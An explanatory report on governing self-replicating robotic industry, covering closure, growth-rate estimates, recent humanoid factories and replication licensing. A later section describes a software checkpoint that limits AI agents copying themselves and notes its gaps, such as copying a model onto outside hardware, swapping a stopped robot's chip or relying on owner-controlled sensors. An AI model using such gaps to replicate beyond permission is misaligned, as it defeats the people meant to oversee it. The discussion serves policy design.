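# Governing self-sustaining robotic industry: who authorises machine replication and how productive capacity is distributed

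## What is a self-sustaining robotic industry, and how near is one?

A self-sustaining robotic industry is a network of automated mines, power plants, factories and robots that can maintain and enlarge itself with little or no human labour. None exists. Mathematicians and engineers have studied the idea since the mid-twentieth century, first as a puzzle about automata and later as a way to build on the Moon. It moved slightly closer to commercial practice in 2026, when two Chinese companies started up factories that use a good deal of automation to make humanoid robots, including, in one factory, the robots themselves.

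A self-sustaining robotic industry could grow quickly, so it matters to government who decides whether it may expand and who ends up with the machines. Today a company that wants a second factory must find people to build it and work in it. If machines did both jobs, a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth, and some researchers think industry could then double in about a year.

### What has to copy itself

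Machine replication is the making of new productive machines by existing ones. A humanoid robot may be able to assemble another from ready-made parts, but it cannot smelt the aluminium, wind the motors and etch the chips. A large collection of different machines might do all of that between them. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out that a factory that could make and assemble all of its own parts would replicate, even if no single machine inside it could.

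Replication is also easy if someone else supplies good enough parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, gives the example of a robot that reproduces, on a loose definition, just by pushing a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. So when a company announces that its robots are building robots, the significance of the claim depends on what the parts were and who made them.

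A ball bearing, which lets a robot's joint turn with little friction, consists of two steel rings with a row of hard steel balls between them. The usual steel contains about 1 per cent carbon and 1.5 per cent chromium, so making it requires at least two mines, one for iron ore and one for chromite. A furnace reduces the ore to iron, a smelter uses a great deal of electricity to turn the chromite into an alloy, and a mill rolls the finished steel into bar and wire. Presses form the wire into rough balls, furnaces harden them, and lapping machines polish them until they are round to within a fraction of a thousandth of a millimetre. Lathes and grinders shape the rings, using abrasives from other mines and furnaces. The spindles of these machines run on precision bearings, as do the generators that power them, so an industry needs existing bearings to make new ones.

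An industry's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that it can produce without outside supply. A robot factory that buys its bearings has a gap in its closure, and it still has one if it makes the bearings but buys the steel. An industry with a gap can still grow, but its growth depends on a supplier. Suppose a 100-ton industry makes 95 per cent of the mass of its new machines and buys the rest. To double four times, to 1,600 tons, it must add 1,500 tons and buy 75 of them. After seven doublings it has bought 635 tons, more than six times its starting weight. In general, an industry of mass M with closure c needs (1 − c)(2ⁿ − 1)M of outside supply to double n times. Measuring closure by mass understates the dependence, because some light parts are very hard to make. A processor weighs a few grams, but making it takes one of the most complicated kinds of factory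 there are.

Labour can also be a gap in closure. Freitas and Merkle accept that a factory might contain every tool needed to make another like it and still require human operators. Such a factory lacks only closure of process control. Their nearest example is an assembly plant, on sale for $3.2 million, with which a developing country could make more than 700 kinds of small factory, from nail works to battery works. The sales literature did not make clear whether those factories would be enough to reproduce the assembly plant itself. By the same reasoning, the world economy as a whole is already closed in parts and materials, since it has no outside suppliers, but it still relies on the labour of several billion people to replicate its machines.

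The seed is the smallest set of machines, parts, designs and software from which a self-sustaining industry can grow. The size needed depends on its surroundings, so a seed in an industrial city with a power grid could be far smaller than one in a desert. Doubling time is how long the industry's stock of machines, or its physical output, takes to double. If the doubling time T is constant, a stock grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over a period t, so a doubling time of one year means roughly thousandfold growth in ten years.

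The term is easily confused with ordinary sales growth. PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker of personal robots, announced its 5,000th robot on 25 October 2026 and its 10,000th fourteen days later, doubling its total output, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. But these robots are consumer goods for homes, shops and schools, and they do not add to the stock of machines that could build more of them.

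### From the automaton to the unmanned factory

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to treat machine reproduction as a serious problem. A standard objection held that self-copying was logically impossible, because a machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's informal design, the kinematic machine, avoids this regress. As Freitas and Gilbreath describe it, the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts with a memory tape of instructions. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape specifies, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together until it has built a duplicate with a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the duplicate on. The tape doesn't have to describe itself because the machine uses it twice, first as instructions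 and then as something to copy.

To treat the problem rigorously, von Neumann followed a suggestion from the mathematician Stan Ulam and used an infinite grid with a simple automaton in every square. Each automaton can be in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. He proved that a pattern on this grid could compute anything a general-purpose computer can and build any machine that the available parts allow, including a copy of itself. He barely addressed whether such machines could improve from one generation to the next.

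The proof answers only the logical objection. The kinematic machine draws on a supply of fairly sophisticated parts that it does not have to make. In the summer of 1980, NASA's study took up the question of where those parts come from, which is known as closure.

The study team proposed a factory on the Moon that could make copies of itself, each able to make more. They reasoned that any lunar factory would eventually exhaust its local ore or fall into disrepair, and that sending people to rebuild it would be costly and dangerous. The plan was to land a 100-ton seed with access only to local resources and established ways of processing materials, and to let it expand until it could carry out every function needed for replication and production. The team asked whether such a system could supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needed. They set out a procedure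 for finding and closing the gaps, to be repeated because each new machine brings new needs. Anything the factory still could not supply would have to be sent by rocket from Earth. People would reprogram the factory remotely, and new units could be larger than earlier ones or organised differently. Replication in this sense includes much of what industry would call expansion.

While the team was still working on paper designs, FANUC, a Japanese maker of machine-tool controls, was preparing to open a factory in which robots made robots. The $38 million plant near Lake Yamanaka started up in January 1981. Freitas and Merkle record that it ran one or two of its three shifts with nobody present, and that the company expected it to produce about $70 million of robots and other equipment in the first year with a supervisory staff of 100. FANUC expected output to reach $300 million within five years,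 partly by using its own robots, with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce for that output. The plant was unprofitable and eventually closed. FANUC tried again in April 1998 with a two-armed robot that assembled smaller robots, using a three-dimensional vision sensor to find the parts and six force sensors to correct position errors. Freitas and Merkle are willing to call these robots self-replicating, with the qualification "given parts".

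That is a large qualification, and forecasters have tended to overlook it. In 1995 Raj Reddy, who headed the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the things that would be within technological reach in twenty years, but no such system existed by 2015.

### Liuzhou and Guangzhou, late 2026

UBTECH Robotics, a humanoid-robot maker from Shenzhen, opened a factory in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026), a short notice from the state news agency, gives the two figures that every other account repeats, a capacity of 10,000 industrial humanoids a year and one robot finished every ten minutes. 张 and 刘 (2026) give the fullest description in *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台*, a report for Shenzhen's news site. They explain that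 the 10,000 is planned capacity and that UBTECH designed the line to finish a robot every ten minutes.

At one robot every ten minutes, UBTECH's annual figure of 10,000 corresponds to about 1,670 hours of production, or roughly one eight-hour shift on 208 days. A line that kept up that pace day and night would produce more than 52,000 robots a year. MixNews, a Latvian site, points out that ten minutes is the gap between one finished robot and the next, with many under construction at once. Final testing alone takes more than four hours per robot, so at full pace at least 24 must be under test at any moment.

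UBTECH's slogan for the plant is "robots building robots", though its humanoids mostly move materials and more specialised machines do the building. Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, which follows the company's statement, reports that UBTECH's own Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 models take boxes off pallets, stack them, and load and carry parts. For final assembly, the plant uses collaborative arms (robot arms that can safely share a bench with people), power-assisted manipulators, driverless carts and rotating worktables. A separate automatic system feeds and tightens the more than 2,000 screws in each humanoid.

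People still work at the Liuzhou factory. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that human operators work with the robots even at loading and transport, and Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* adds that workers share the precision assembly with special-purpose equipment. MixNews notes that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do alone. Neither Global Times nor 张 and 刘 give a headcount. Without those two numbers, one cannot tell whether Liuzhou is closer to an unmanned factory than FANUC's plant was in 1981.

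It is also unclear how soon the factory will run at capacity. IT之家's *优必选机器人再进车企* reports that UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, and Gasgoo reports that it sold 921 in the first half of 2026. Sales were rising steeply, but they would have to reach about five times the first-half rate to absorb 10,000 a year.

The parts come from outside the factory. Sözcü lists batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings, electronics and sensors among the things that China's broad manufacturing network can supply. UBTECH's vice-president Pang Jianxin told Global Times that without this network, mass-producing complex components would be "extremely difficult" unless the company gave up its cost advantage. On 29 November UBTECH presented a new model, the Walker S3, with half as many screws as its predecessor and 66 per cent fewer wiring harnesses. The company put the Chinese share of the robot's supply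 chain at over 93 per cent, according to IT之家's *优必选发布全新一代工业人形机器人 Walker S3，供应链全链条国产化率超 93%*. This figure measures how far one country can supply itself, through many companies and their employees, and the Liuzhou factory's own closure must be very much lower. The national figure may still be more interesting to a government, since a state can coordinate suppliers that a single firm must pay.

XPeng, an electric-car maker, announced its humanoid robot production line in Guangzhou on 8 September. At the launch, a humanoid called IRON completed automated final assembly and walked off the line by itself. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports the company's claim that more than 80 per cent of the line's core manufacturing processes are automated, but does not specify which processes count as core or how many people work on the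 rest. The line is an automated factory that makes robots, and there is no suggestion that IRON robots help build other IRON robots. Their first jobs are to receive customers, show them cars, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items.

It was also still in preliminary commissioning in September, and not yet in regular production, according to 24 Chasa's *Автомобилна компания започна да бълва хуманоидни роботи като коли*. The year-end target has since slipped slightly. Faisal's *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (2026) reported from the company's 25 November event that mass production would begin in January 2027, on a line built to finish a robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity. The first production robots are to go to XPeng's own shops early that year, and outside customers must wait until the second quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地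 整機出口將翻倍增長*.

By this section's definition, both companies have automated part of the last step in a very long production chain. Neither claims to make its robots from ore, to generate its own power with machines it has built, or to operate without people. The number of robots is growing fast (China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, Global Times reported in November), and more robots will make it cheaper to automate the earlier steps. But humanoids that can carry boxes do not automate bearing works, smelters or chip factories, where most of the work needed for a self-sustaining industry remains.

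### Permission and capacity

That distance leaves time to settle two questions, though nobody can say how much time. The first is who may permit an automated industry to copy itself, and on what terms. The second is how to distribute productive capacity, which is the most that an actor's machines can make in a given time. This includes deciding how much capacity one company or state may control, who should own it, and who should receive its output.

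Safety regulators can't decide who may replicate machines separately from competition authorities' decisions about how productive capacity is distributed, because a permit to replicate is also a permit to gain capacity. A permit for an ordinary car factory lets its owner make more cars, while a permit to replicate lets its owner make more of the machines that build factories, so the gain compounds. Suppose that two companies of equal size apply, and a regulator allows one to double its capacity twice while still reviewing the other's application. The first company now has four fifths of their joint capacity, even if the regulator considered only safety.

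## How fast could such an industry grow?

The value of a permit to replicate depends on how quickly its holder can use it. Two recent estimates put the doubling time of a fully automated industry at about a year. In the central scenario of a third study, which counts only humanoid robots, people still outnumber the robots in 2100. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first two estimates assume that machines can do all the work of making machines, while the third study's central scenario assumes that they do none of it.

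The case for fast growth depends on robots ending the shortage of workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that industrial output could double "every few years or even months" if robots could replace almost all skilled labour. This refers to physical output rather than GDP, which can mislead when prices collapse. Farming, for example, became so productive that its share of the economy shrank even as it produced more food.

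### How long a factory takes to repay its cost

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls rapid, accelerating growth in physical production once robots can build more robots and factories an "industrial explosion". Its "rough research note" *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides this growth into three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally very small machines build things faster than large ones can.

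The first stage gives a one-time increase in output of about tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar get this estimate by multiplying three rough factors. Better instructions might make the average worker about twice as productive, close to the best workers today. Better management might bring ordinary firms up to the level of the top ones, for a factor of three. People who lose office jobs to AI might double the manual workforce. The product is twelve, which they round down. The factor of three seems the most doubtful, because top firms often also have better equipment, which advice alone doesn't supply.

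For the second stage they estimate the doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories make in a year with what the factories are worth. If a $1 billion factory produces $1 billion of new factories and machines a year, the stock can double in a year, and if it produces half as much, doubling takes two. So the doubling time is the value of the capital divided by the value added each year. (The note's summary table has this fraction upside down, but the worked example is right.)

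The note puts US manufacturing's value added in 2022 at $2.6bn and its physical capital at $5.4bn, but both figures must be in trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series puts manufacturing value added that year at $2.684 trillion, and the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* shows that manufacturing corporations already held $1.17 trillion of plant and equipment in late 2000. The error doesn't affect the ratio of capital to annual value added, which is still about two years.

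Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. They lengthen it because large factories often take more than a year to build and because of the cost of human labour, which they put at very roughly half the cost of producing capital. That share is a little high but not unreasonable, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wages and salaries* series, which excludes pensions and other benefits, gives $1,024 billion for manufacturing in 2022, or 38 per cent of value added. But automated factories could run all night, and very capable AI managers might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their adjusted estimate is "roughly 1 year or less".

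Nobody has measured that last factor, and without it the answer stays near two years. The method also covers only manufacturing. A factory that makes machines buys its electricity and metal from power stations and smelters, but an industry with high closure would have to build those too. Power stations in particular need a lot of capital relative to their output.

The other way to estimate growth is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, twice as productively as the average person, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months. But the $100,000 includes only a small yearly charge for the factory, because the owner might spread the factory's cost over ten years. An industry that doubled every year would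 have to build a new factory within the year, which would make that charge ten times larger. Building quickly also costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering might then halve it.

Davidson and Hadshar rightly give this route less weight, because it values a robot's work at a human wage. Wages are high because workers are scarce, and a robot industry would end that scarcity. The note's results are also inconsistent, since both routes give an estimate of about a year but the appendix concludes with "a few years, rather than months or decades". For comparison, the note reports that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

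These figures assume that robot technology does not improve. From cost data on other industries, Forethought guesses that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and each of the first three takes a year, then the next three take eighteen months in total and the three after that take nine months. Continued indefinitely, this pattern would produce an infinite number of robots by the six-year mark, so some physical limit must slow growth well before then.

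The note uses biology to estimate the limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so perhaps machines could eventually double in days or weeks. But flies and rats eat ready-made organic molecules, much as a factory might use parts made elsewhere. Their growth is evidence that copying can be fast when complex inputs are plentiful, but only weak evidence about machines that must start from ore.

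### What every industry needs from every other

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a method that includes the power stations and smelters. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also run robots, and then calculates how fast an economy staffed by those robots could grow.

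The calculation uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. John von Neumann, whose self-copying automaton began the theory of machine replication, showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described by such tables can grow.

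An invented economy with two industries shows the idea. One makes metal and the other makes machines, and both need machines to do it.

| To produce, in one year | Machines at work | Metal used up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ton of metal | 0.2 | 0.2 tons |
| 1 machine | 0.5 | 2 tons |

A hypothetical economy starts the year with 100 machines that never wear out. If 50 of them work on metal, they make 250 tons, of which the metalworks itself uses 50. The remaining 200 tons are enough for 100 new machines, which the other 50 machines can build, so the economy ends the year with 200. Any other split produces fewer machines. With 60 machines on metal, the other 40 can build only 80 new ones, and 80 tons of metal are left over. With 40 on metal, there is only enough metal for 80 new machines. The economy's maximum growth rate is therefore 100 per cent a year.

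For many industries the same reasoning becomes a matrix equation. Let x list the output of each industry, A the inputs that each uses up per unit of output, and B the capital that each must hold per unit. If people consume nothing and capital doesn't wear out, balanced growth at rate g requires

x = Ax + gBx.

Output must cover the inputs used up and the new capital needed for growth. In the two-industry economy, solving for the growth rate g gives 1, or 100 per cent a year, and the right proportion of metal to machines is 2.5 tons per machine.

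Binder applies von Neumann's method to the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Tables for other advanced economies give similar results. Robots and chips are a small part of total output, so making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the rate. Even allowing for construction time, the economy doubles in well under two years.

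All of this assumes that the economy reinvests everything. If it reinvests half, he finds a doubling time of 20 months. The result is similar in the two-industry economy, where the stock of machines grows by 50 per cent a year and doubles in 20.5 months if people take half of each year's new machines for their own use. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. More factories would be of little use without workers to staff them.

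The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the right machines in the right proportions. In Binder's separate 71-sector model of the transition, the whole economy takes several years to double for the first time. Machine tools are scarce at the start, and robots are even scarcer. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors bid for machinery and builders, and factories might even hire more people during the boom.

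Binder thinks the true maximum is higher, because industries designed their 2017 methods around human workers. He may be right, but the tables don't show whether robots could do each job, which matters more. They record human labour as a cost, which is easy to replace with another cost, and they don't distinguish a job that no robot could do at any price from one that a robot could do tomorrow. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current AI systems were not close to AGI.

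### Growth that sustains itself but stays slow

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, treat humanoid robots as a population with births and deaths. They leave out industrial arms, vehicles and other specialised machines. Their central quantity is the production-feedback number, which is the rate at which working robots add new robots, divided by the rate at which robots retire. They write it as

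P = (r/δ) e^(Ka),

where r is the number of new robots that each working robot contributes a year through the whole robot-run industry, δ is the share that retires each year, and a is the stock in billions. K describes feedback. If it is positive, each robot becomes more productive as the stock grows, and if it is negative, less productive. Above P = 1 the stock grows without outside manufacturing, and below it retirements win.

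When K is zero, the stock grows at a rate of r − δ. If robots last L years on average, then δ = 1/L and the doubling time is

T = L ln 2 / (P − 1).

The central path doesn't use this number. It starts with an estimate of 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and a projection of a billion in 2050, and fits a curve for factories that people organise. Extended to 2100, the curve reaches 3.96 billion humanoids, compared with a United Nations projection of 10.19 billion people. Because the curve leaves out robots that make robots, the result extends an ordinary market forecast and can't show how fast a self-sustaining industry would grow.

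Zaccone and colleagues then ask how much robot-made production would close the gap. If it began in 2050, with no feedback, a net contribution of 0.03 robots per robot per year would close it by 2100. If robots last ten years, a tenth of the stock retires each year, so the gross rate must be 0.13, which gives a production-feedback number of 1.3. This population would sustain itself, but on its own it would take about 23 years to double. To double in one year, it would need a gross rate of 0.79 and a production-feedback number of about 7.9.

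So an industry can pass the threshold without growing explosively, and we know very little about its speed if we know only that P exceeds 1. If P is 2, the industry doubles in seven years when robots last ten years, but in three and a half when they last five. With positive feedback, an industry below the threshold could also cross it just by growing. If r/δ were 0.95 and K were 0.1, it would cross at about 510 million robots.

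The same study includes a test, described as deliberately extreme, in which there are as many humanoid robots as humans by 2050. That needs growth of 73.5 per cent a year for 25 years, or a doubling every 15 months. Binder's basic estimate is faster still. The two calculations rest on different assumptions about whether and when machines will take over making machines, and neither settles that question. Measurements could help, and Zaccone and colleagues recommend recording robot production, retirements, working hours and the share of robot manufacturing done by robots. That share is still missing for UBTECH's Liuzhou plant.

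### What might slow it down

Some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years. This works if most people can learn the remaining task. If the task is maintaining chip-making equipment, for example, most of the freed workers couldn't do it, and labour would run short much sooner.

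Roboticists are best placed to judge whether robots will have the necessary skill. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general dexterity of robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", although they expected rapid improvement. Binder thinks the problem is control, not hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robot arms, so machines can do delicate work if something competent guides them. These examples are good evidence of what the hardware can do but weaker evidence about cost, because remote operation has mostly been worth the money only where a person could not be present.

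Incomplete closure limits growth more as an industry gets larger. Suppose the 100-ton industry in the earlier example buys in 5 per cent of the mass of its new machines, and its supplier can provide at most 10 tons a year. The industry can double to 200 tons and again to 400, because the second doubling needs 10 tons of bought-in parts. After that it can add only 200 tons a year, however many robots it has, so its growth is no longer exponential. Binder avoids this problem by assuming an autonomous sector that needs nothing from the rest of the economy. A whole country or a group of trading countries might come close to that, but a single firm would find it much harder.

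Construction delays matter less than one might expect. Suppose an industry would double in a year if every new machine started work at once, but each has to wait D years for its factory. Its growth rate g then satisfies

g = 0.69 e^(−gD).

A wait of one year lengthens the doubling time to about 19 months, and a wait of two years lengthens it to two years. That fits Binder's finding of well under two years. Human builders can also expand quickly when they have the money. American spending on factory buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, then slipped to $219 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and they measure spending rather than factories in operation.

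Energy looks like a harder constraint. If a solar panel took a year to generate the energy that went into making it, an industry that used all its power to make new panels would need about eight months to double. If half the power went to mines, mills and robots, it would need 17 months. Binder estimates that an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would have a doubling time closer to two years than one. Zaccone and colleagues leave energy out of their equations and give this as a reason not to read their fastest paths as forecasts.

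Binder expects oil to be the only raw material that runs truly short. Mining accounts for about 1 per cent of output, so even a tenfold rise in its cost would add only about 9 per cent to the total cost of output. But mines also take time to open. If that takes three years and industry doubles every year, each round of new mines must be eight times as large as the last, and someone must commit to it three years ahead. Automated firms could plan that way, but they would have to be confident of the demand.

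New technology also takes time to spread. Binder calls a few years' delay a rounding error, given that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. For a regulator, though, those years could be most of the time available. Binder adds that firms and households took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But robots are harder to adopt than a chatbot, which needs only a browser, because the user has to buy them, install them and rearrange a factory. Binder also expects regulation to delay the process, but not to stop it.

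Binder complains that economists have mostly declined to consider the question. He objects that a Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate, that AI would add about 1 per cent to American GDP over a decade, essentially holds AI at its 2023 abilities. Such an estimate reflects a disagreement about how soon full automation will come, and is little help in predicting how fast an automated economy would grow.

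A more direct objection comes from standard growth theory, which holds that a rich economy needs new ideas to keep growing because adding more of the same machines soon adds little output. The historical record fits this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that accumulating capital explains little of the rise in incomes since the Industrial Revolution. They and Binder reply that those machines always needed people to work with them. That reply is sound if robots can replace all of those people, but if they can replace only most of them, the standard theory applies again once the remaining people are fully occupied.

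### What grows while a regulator decides

Given these objections, a steady one-year doubling time looks optimistic for the early years, and two years or more seems easier to defend. The remaining range still matters a great deal to anyone who has to approve an expansion, because an industry that keeps growing during a regulator's review of length R multiplies its capacity by 2^(R/T), where T is the doubling time.

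| Doubling time | Growth during a six-month review | Growth during a one-year review |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 1.5 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 2 years | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 year | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |

If the industry took a year or more to double, a regulator could review it on roughly the timetable of an ordinary planning or merger inquiry, provided that it assessed the industry at its expected size rather than its size on the day of the application. If the industry doubled every month, which would happen only in Forethought's later stages, case-by-case review would be useless unless growth stopped during the review. Stopping would make the applicant fall behind its rivals, and between states the disadvantage could be military. Binder notes that a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

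The early doublings would also be hard to see. An autonomous sector that started at 0.1 per cent of industry and doubled every year would add less than 1 per cent to total output in its first three years. If the rest of industry did not grow, the sector would be about an eighth as large as the rest after seven years and just as large after ten. A regulator who relied on national output figures would probably notice the sector only a few doublings before it caught up.

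## What would a permission to replicate cover, and how could machines be held to it?

A replication licence is advance permission to enlarge an automated industry by a stated amount or under stated rules. Its drafters have to define replication carefully, because ordinary industry already uses machines to help make machines. Toolmakers use lathes to make parts for lathes, and power stations supply electricity to the factories that make turbines. A law that required a licence for every machine used in this way would cover most of engineering.

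Narrower definitions would miss too many systems. Freitas and Merkle define a kinematic replicator as a manufacturing system that can make "an architecturally identical copy of itself". An owner could avoid that definition by changing the layout of each new factory, which NASA's lunar team expected to do anyway. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, defined a self-replicating machine in its 2004 guidelines as one that contains both the tools to build devices like itself and the instructions for doing so. This suits the microscopic machines the guidelines dealt with, but in an industrial network the tools are spread over hundreds of plants and the instructions may sit on a distant server. No single machine would meet the definition, even if the whole network doubled every year.

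### What a rule could count

A licensing law needs a trigger, which determines who must apply, and a unit, which measures how much they may add. Nobody seems to have worked out either for robotic industry, but several existing measures could serve.

| What the rule counts | What an inspector can measure | What escapes | What the rule catches by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot | Serial numbers, sales, retirements | Fixed machinery, driverless carts, faster robots | Shop guides and household robots |
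| Each plant | Building permits, satellite images, grid connections | New lines and extra shifts in existing buildings | Any new factory, whatever it makes |
| Added capacity per year | Rated output, power use, test runs | Later gains from software, unless someone retests | Ordinary investment by staffed factories |
| Degree of closure | Parts lists and purchase records | An industry that splits itself among several companies | Slow-growing firms that make most of their own parts |
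| Absence of human labour | Hours worked per machine built | Firms that keep idle staff on the payroll | Unmanned power stations and warehouses |
| Production-feedback number | Robots built by robots, divided by retirements | A stock just below 1 that more growth will carry past it | A stock that takes decades to double |

Robots are the easiest of these to count, but their number is a poor guide to productive capacity. A regulator who counted only humanoids, as Zaccone and colleagues do in their population study, would put no limit on specialised assembly equipment like that at UBTECH's Liuzhou plant. Counting plants is also unreliable, because Liuzhou could raise its planned output about fivefold by working round the clock in the same building.

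The production-feedback number comes closest to showing a regulator whether the stock of robots would grow without outside manufacturing. But Zaccone and colleagues point out that nobody can yet measure robot-made production and retirements separately. They also suggest that early generations of robots may fail often and later ones last longer, which would raise the number even if the rate of building stayed the same. Suppose that each working robot adds 0.13 new ones a year. If robots last five years on average, the production-feedback number is 0.65 and the stock would shrink without outside manufacturing. If better maintenance extends their lives to ten years, the number rises to 1.3 and the industry crosses the legal threshold, although each robot still adds only 0.13 new ones a year.

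Licensing would probably work best if a firm needed a licence once the hours of human work behind each new machine fell below a set level, and if the licence limited how much capacity the firm could add in a year. To catch firms that employ unneeded staff to avoid the requirement, an inspector could ask for a trial week without staff. Capacity is harder to measure than labour because there is no natural scale for comparing a smelter with a chip factory. A regulator could avoid the comparison by setting separate limits for a few goods that all growth requires, such as machine tools, robots and electricity.

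### One decision, a yearly budget or a standing rule

Case-by-case permission suits a seed or a new site, where the regulator needs to assess location, safety and purpose. It works poorly for routine growth because a fast-growing industry would expand faster than the regulator could review it.

Under an annual capacity budget, the regulator decides once a year how much capacity an owner may add, and the owner decides which machines to build. A budget set as a percentage of existing capacity still allows exponential growth, though at a slower rate, while a fixed budget keeps growth linear. An owner with 1,000 machines and a fixed budget of 200 a year has 3,000 after ten years. A budget of 20 per cent a year also allows 200 machines in the first year, but leads to about 6,200 after ten, doubling every 3.8 years. However, a fixed budget gives the owner a reason to set up a second company with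 its own budget.

A standing rule goes further and lets software decide each case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed scheme of this kind, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, for AI agents, which are systems that act towards a goal without a person approving each step. A registry ties every agent to an identified person or company, and machine-readable contracts set out what the agent may do. A software checkpoint compares each act with those contracts before it takes place, and can allow it, refuse it, forward it or send it to the responsible person.

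The checkpoint tests copying, among other acts. The owner's policy specifies whether an agent may copy itself, for what purpose, how many copies it may make, how many generations may follow and which computers the copies may run on. Each copy must enter the registry when it is made and can never have wider powers than the agent that made it. The limit on generations matters a great deal because if an agent may make three copies, and each copy may do the same down to the fourth generation, a single permission covers 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 copies.

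Blycha and colleagues argue that people must settle all this in advance because agents replicate too fast for people to decide each case. Some cases would still be referred to the responsible person, and a growing collection of copies could refer more than anyone can read. The scheme therefore caps the rate of referrals for the whole collection. If referrals exceed the cap, the checkpoint narrows what the copies may do or stops further copying until the person catches up. No agent may approve a request from a copy it made.

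The proposal's designers admit that it has weaknesses. A rule written in advance can omit something that later matters, and the checkpoint does not restrain anything the rule omits. The scheme also can't prevent someone from copying a freely available model onto hardware outside the system. It can only make the copy harder to use, because registered businesses would refuse to deal with it. How much the safeguards would reduce unlawful conduct is unknown, and Blycha and colleagues plan simulations to measure it.

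Their definition of an agent includes robots, but the scheme is mainly about software, and they leave physical systems to be covered fully in a later paper. The argument from speed is much weaker for factories. A large plant takes months or years to build, so a person has time to review each one, and could review robots in batches. Automatic checking might still be useful if thousands of sites were adding machines every week, but because of the number of decisions rather than their speed.

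Enforcement would also differ. An unregistered program needs computing power and payments from other people, so they can hinder it by refusing to provide them. A self-sustaining industry needs very little from other people, and the higher its closure, the less their refusal matters. But a program can move unnoticed onto someone else's server, while a steelworks needs land, ore and a great deal of electricity, all of which leave traces.

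Physical machines also remain after their permission ends. Blycha and colleagues propose cancelling an agent's credentials along with those of every copy below it. In a robot fitted with a suitable chip, the cancellation would act as a hardware stop, and a robot that lost contact would lose its authority at limits set beforehand. But someone could replace the chip in a stopped robot and put it back to work. The checkpoint's only information about the factory floor would also come from sensors, which the owner may control.

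### Limits built into the machines

Engineers have proposed ways to make the machines themselves depend on permission. Freitas and Merkle classify the control of replication along nine dimensions. The first five are where the instructions are, how many sources of control there are, whether one source can act alone, how abstract the instructions are and how much of the control is human. The other four are how complex the control is, how the machine preserves its goals, whether an outsider can stop it and whether it has a switch that stops it automatically. Whether one source can act alone is especially important for a licence. If the owner and the regulator each hold a key and either key can start production, the owner can build without the regulator's consent. Starting production should therefore require both keys, and either key should be enough to stop it.

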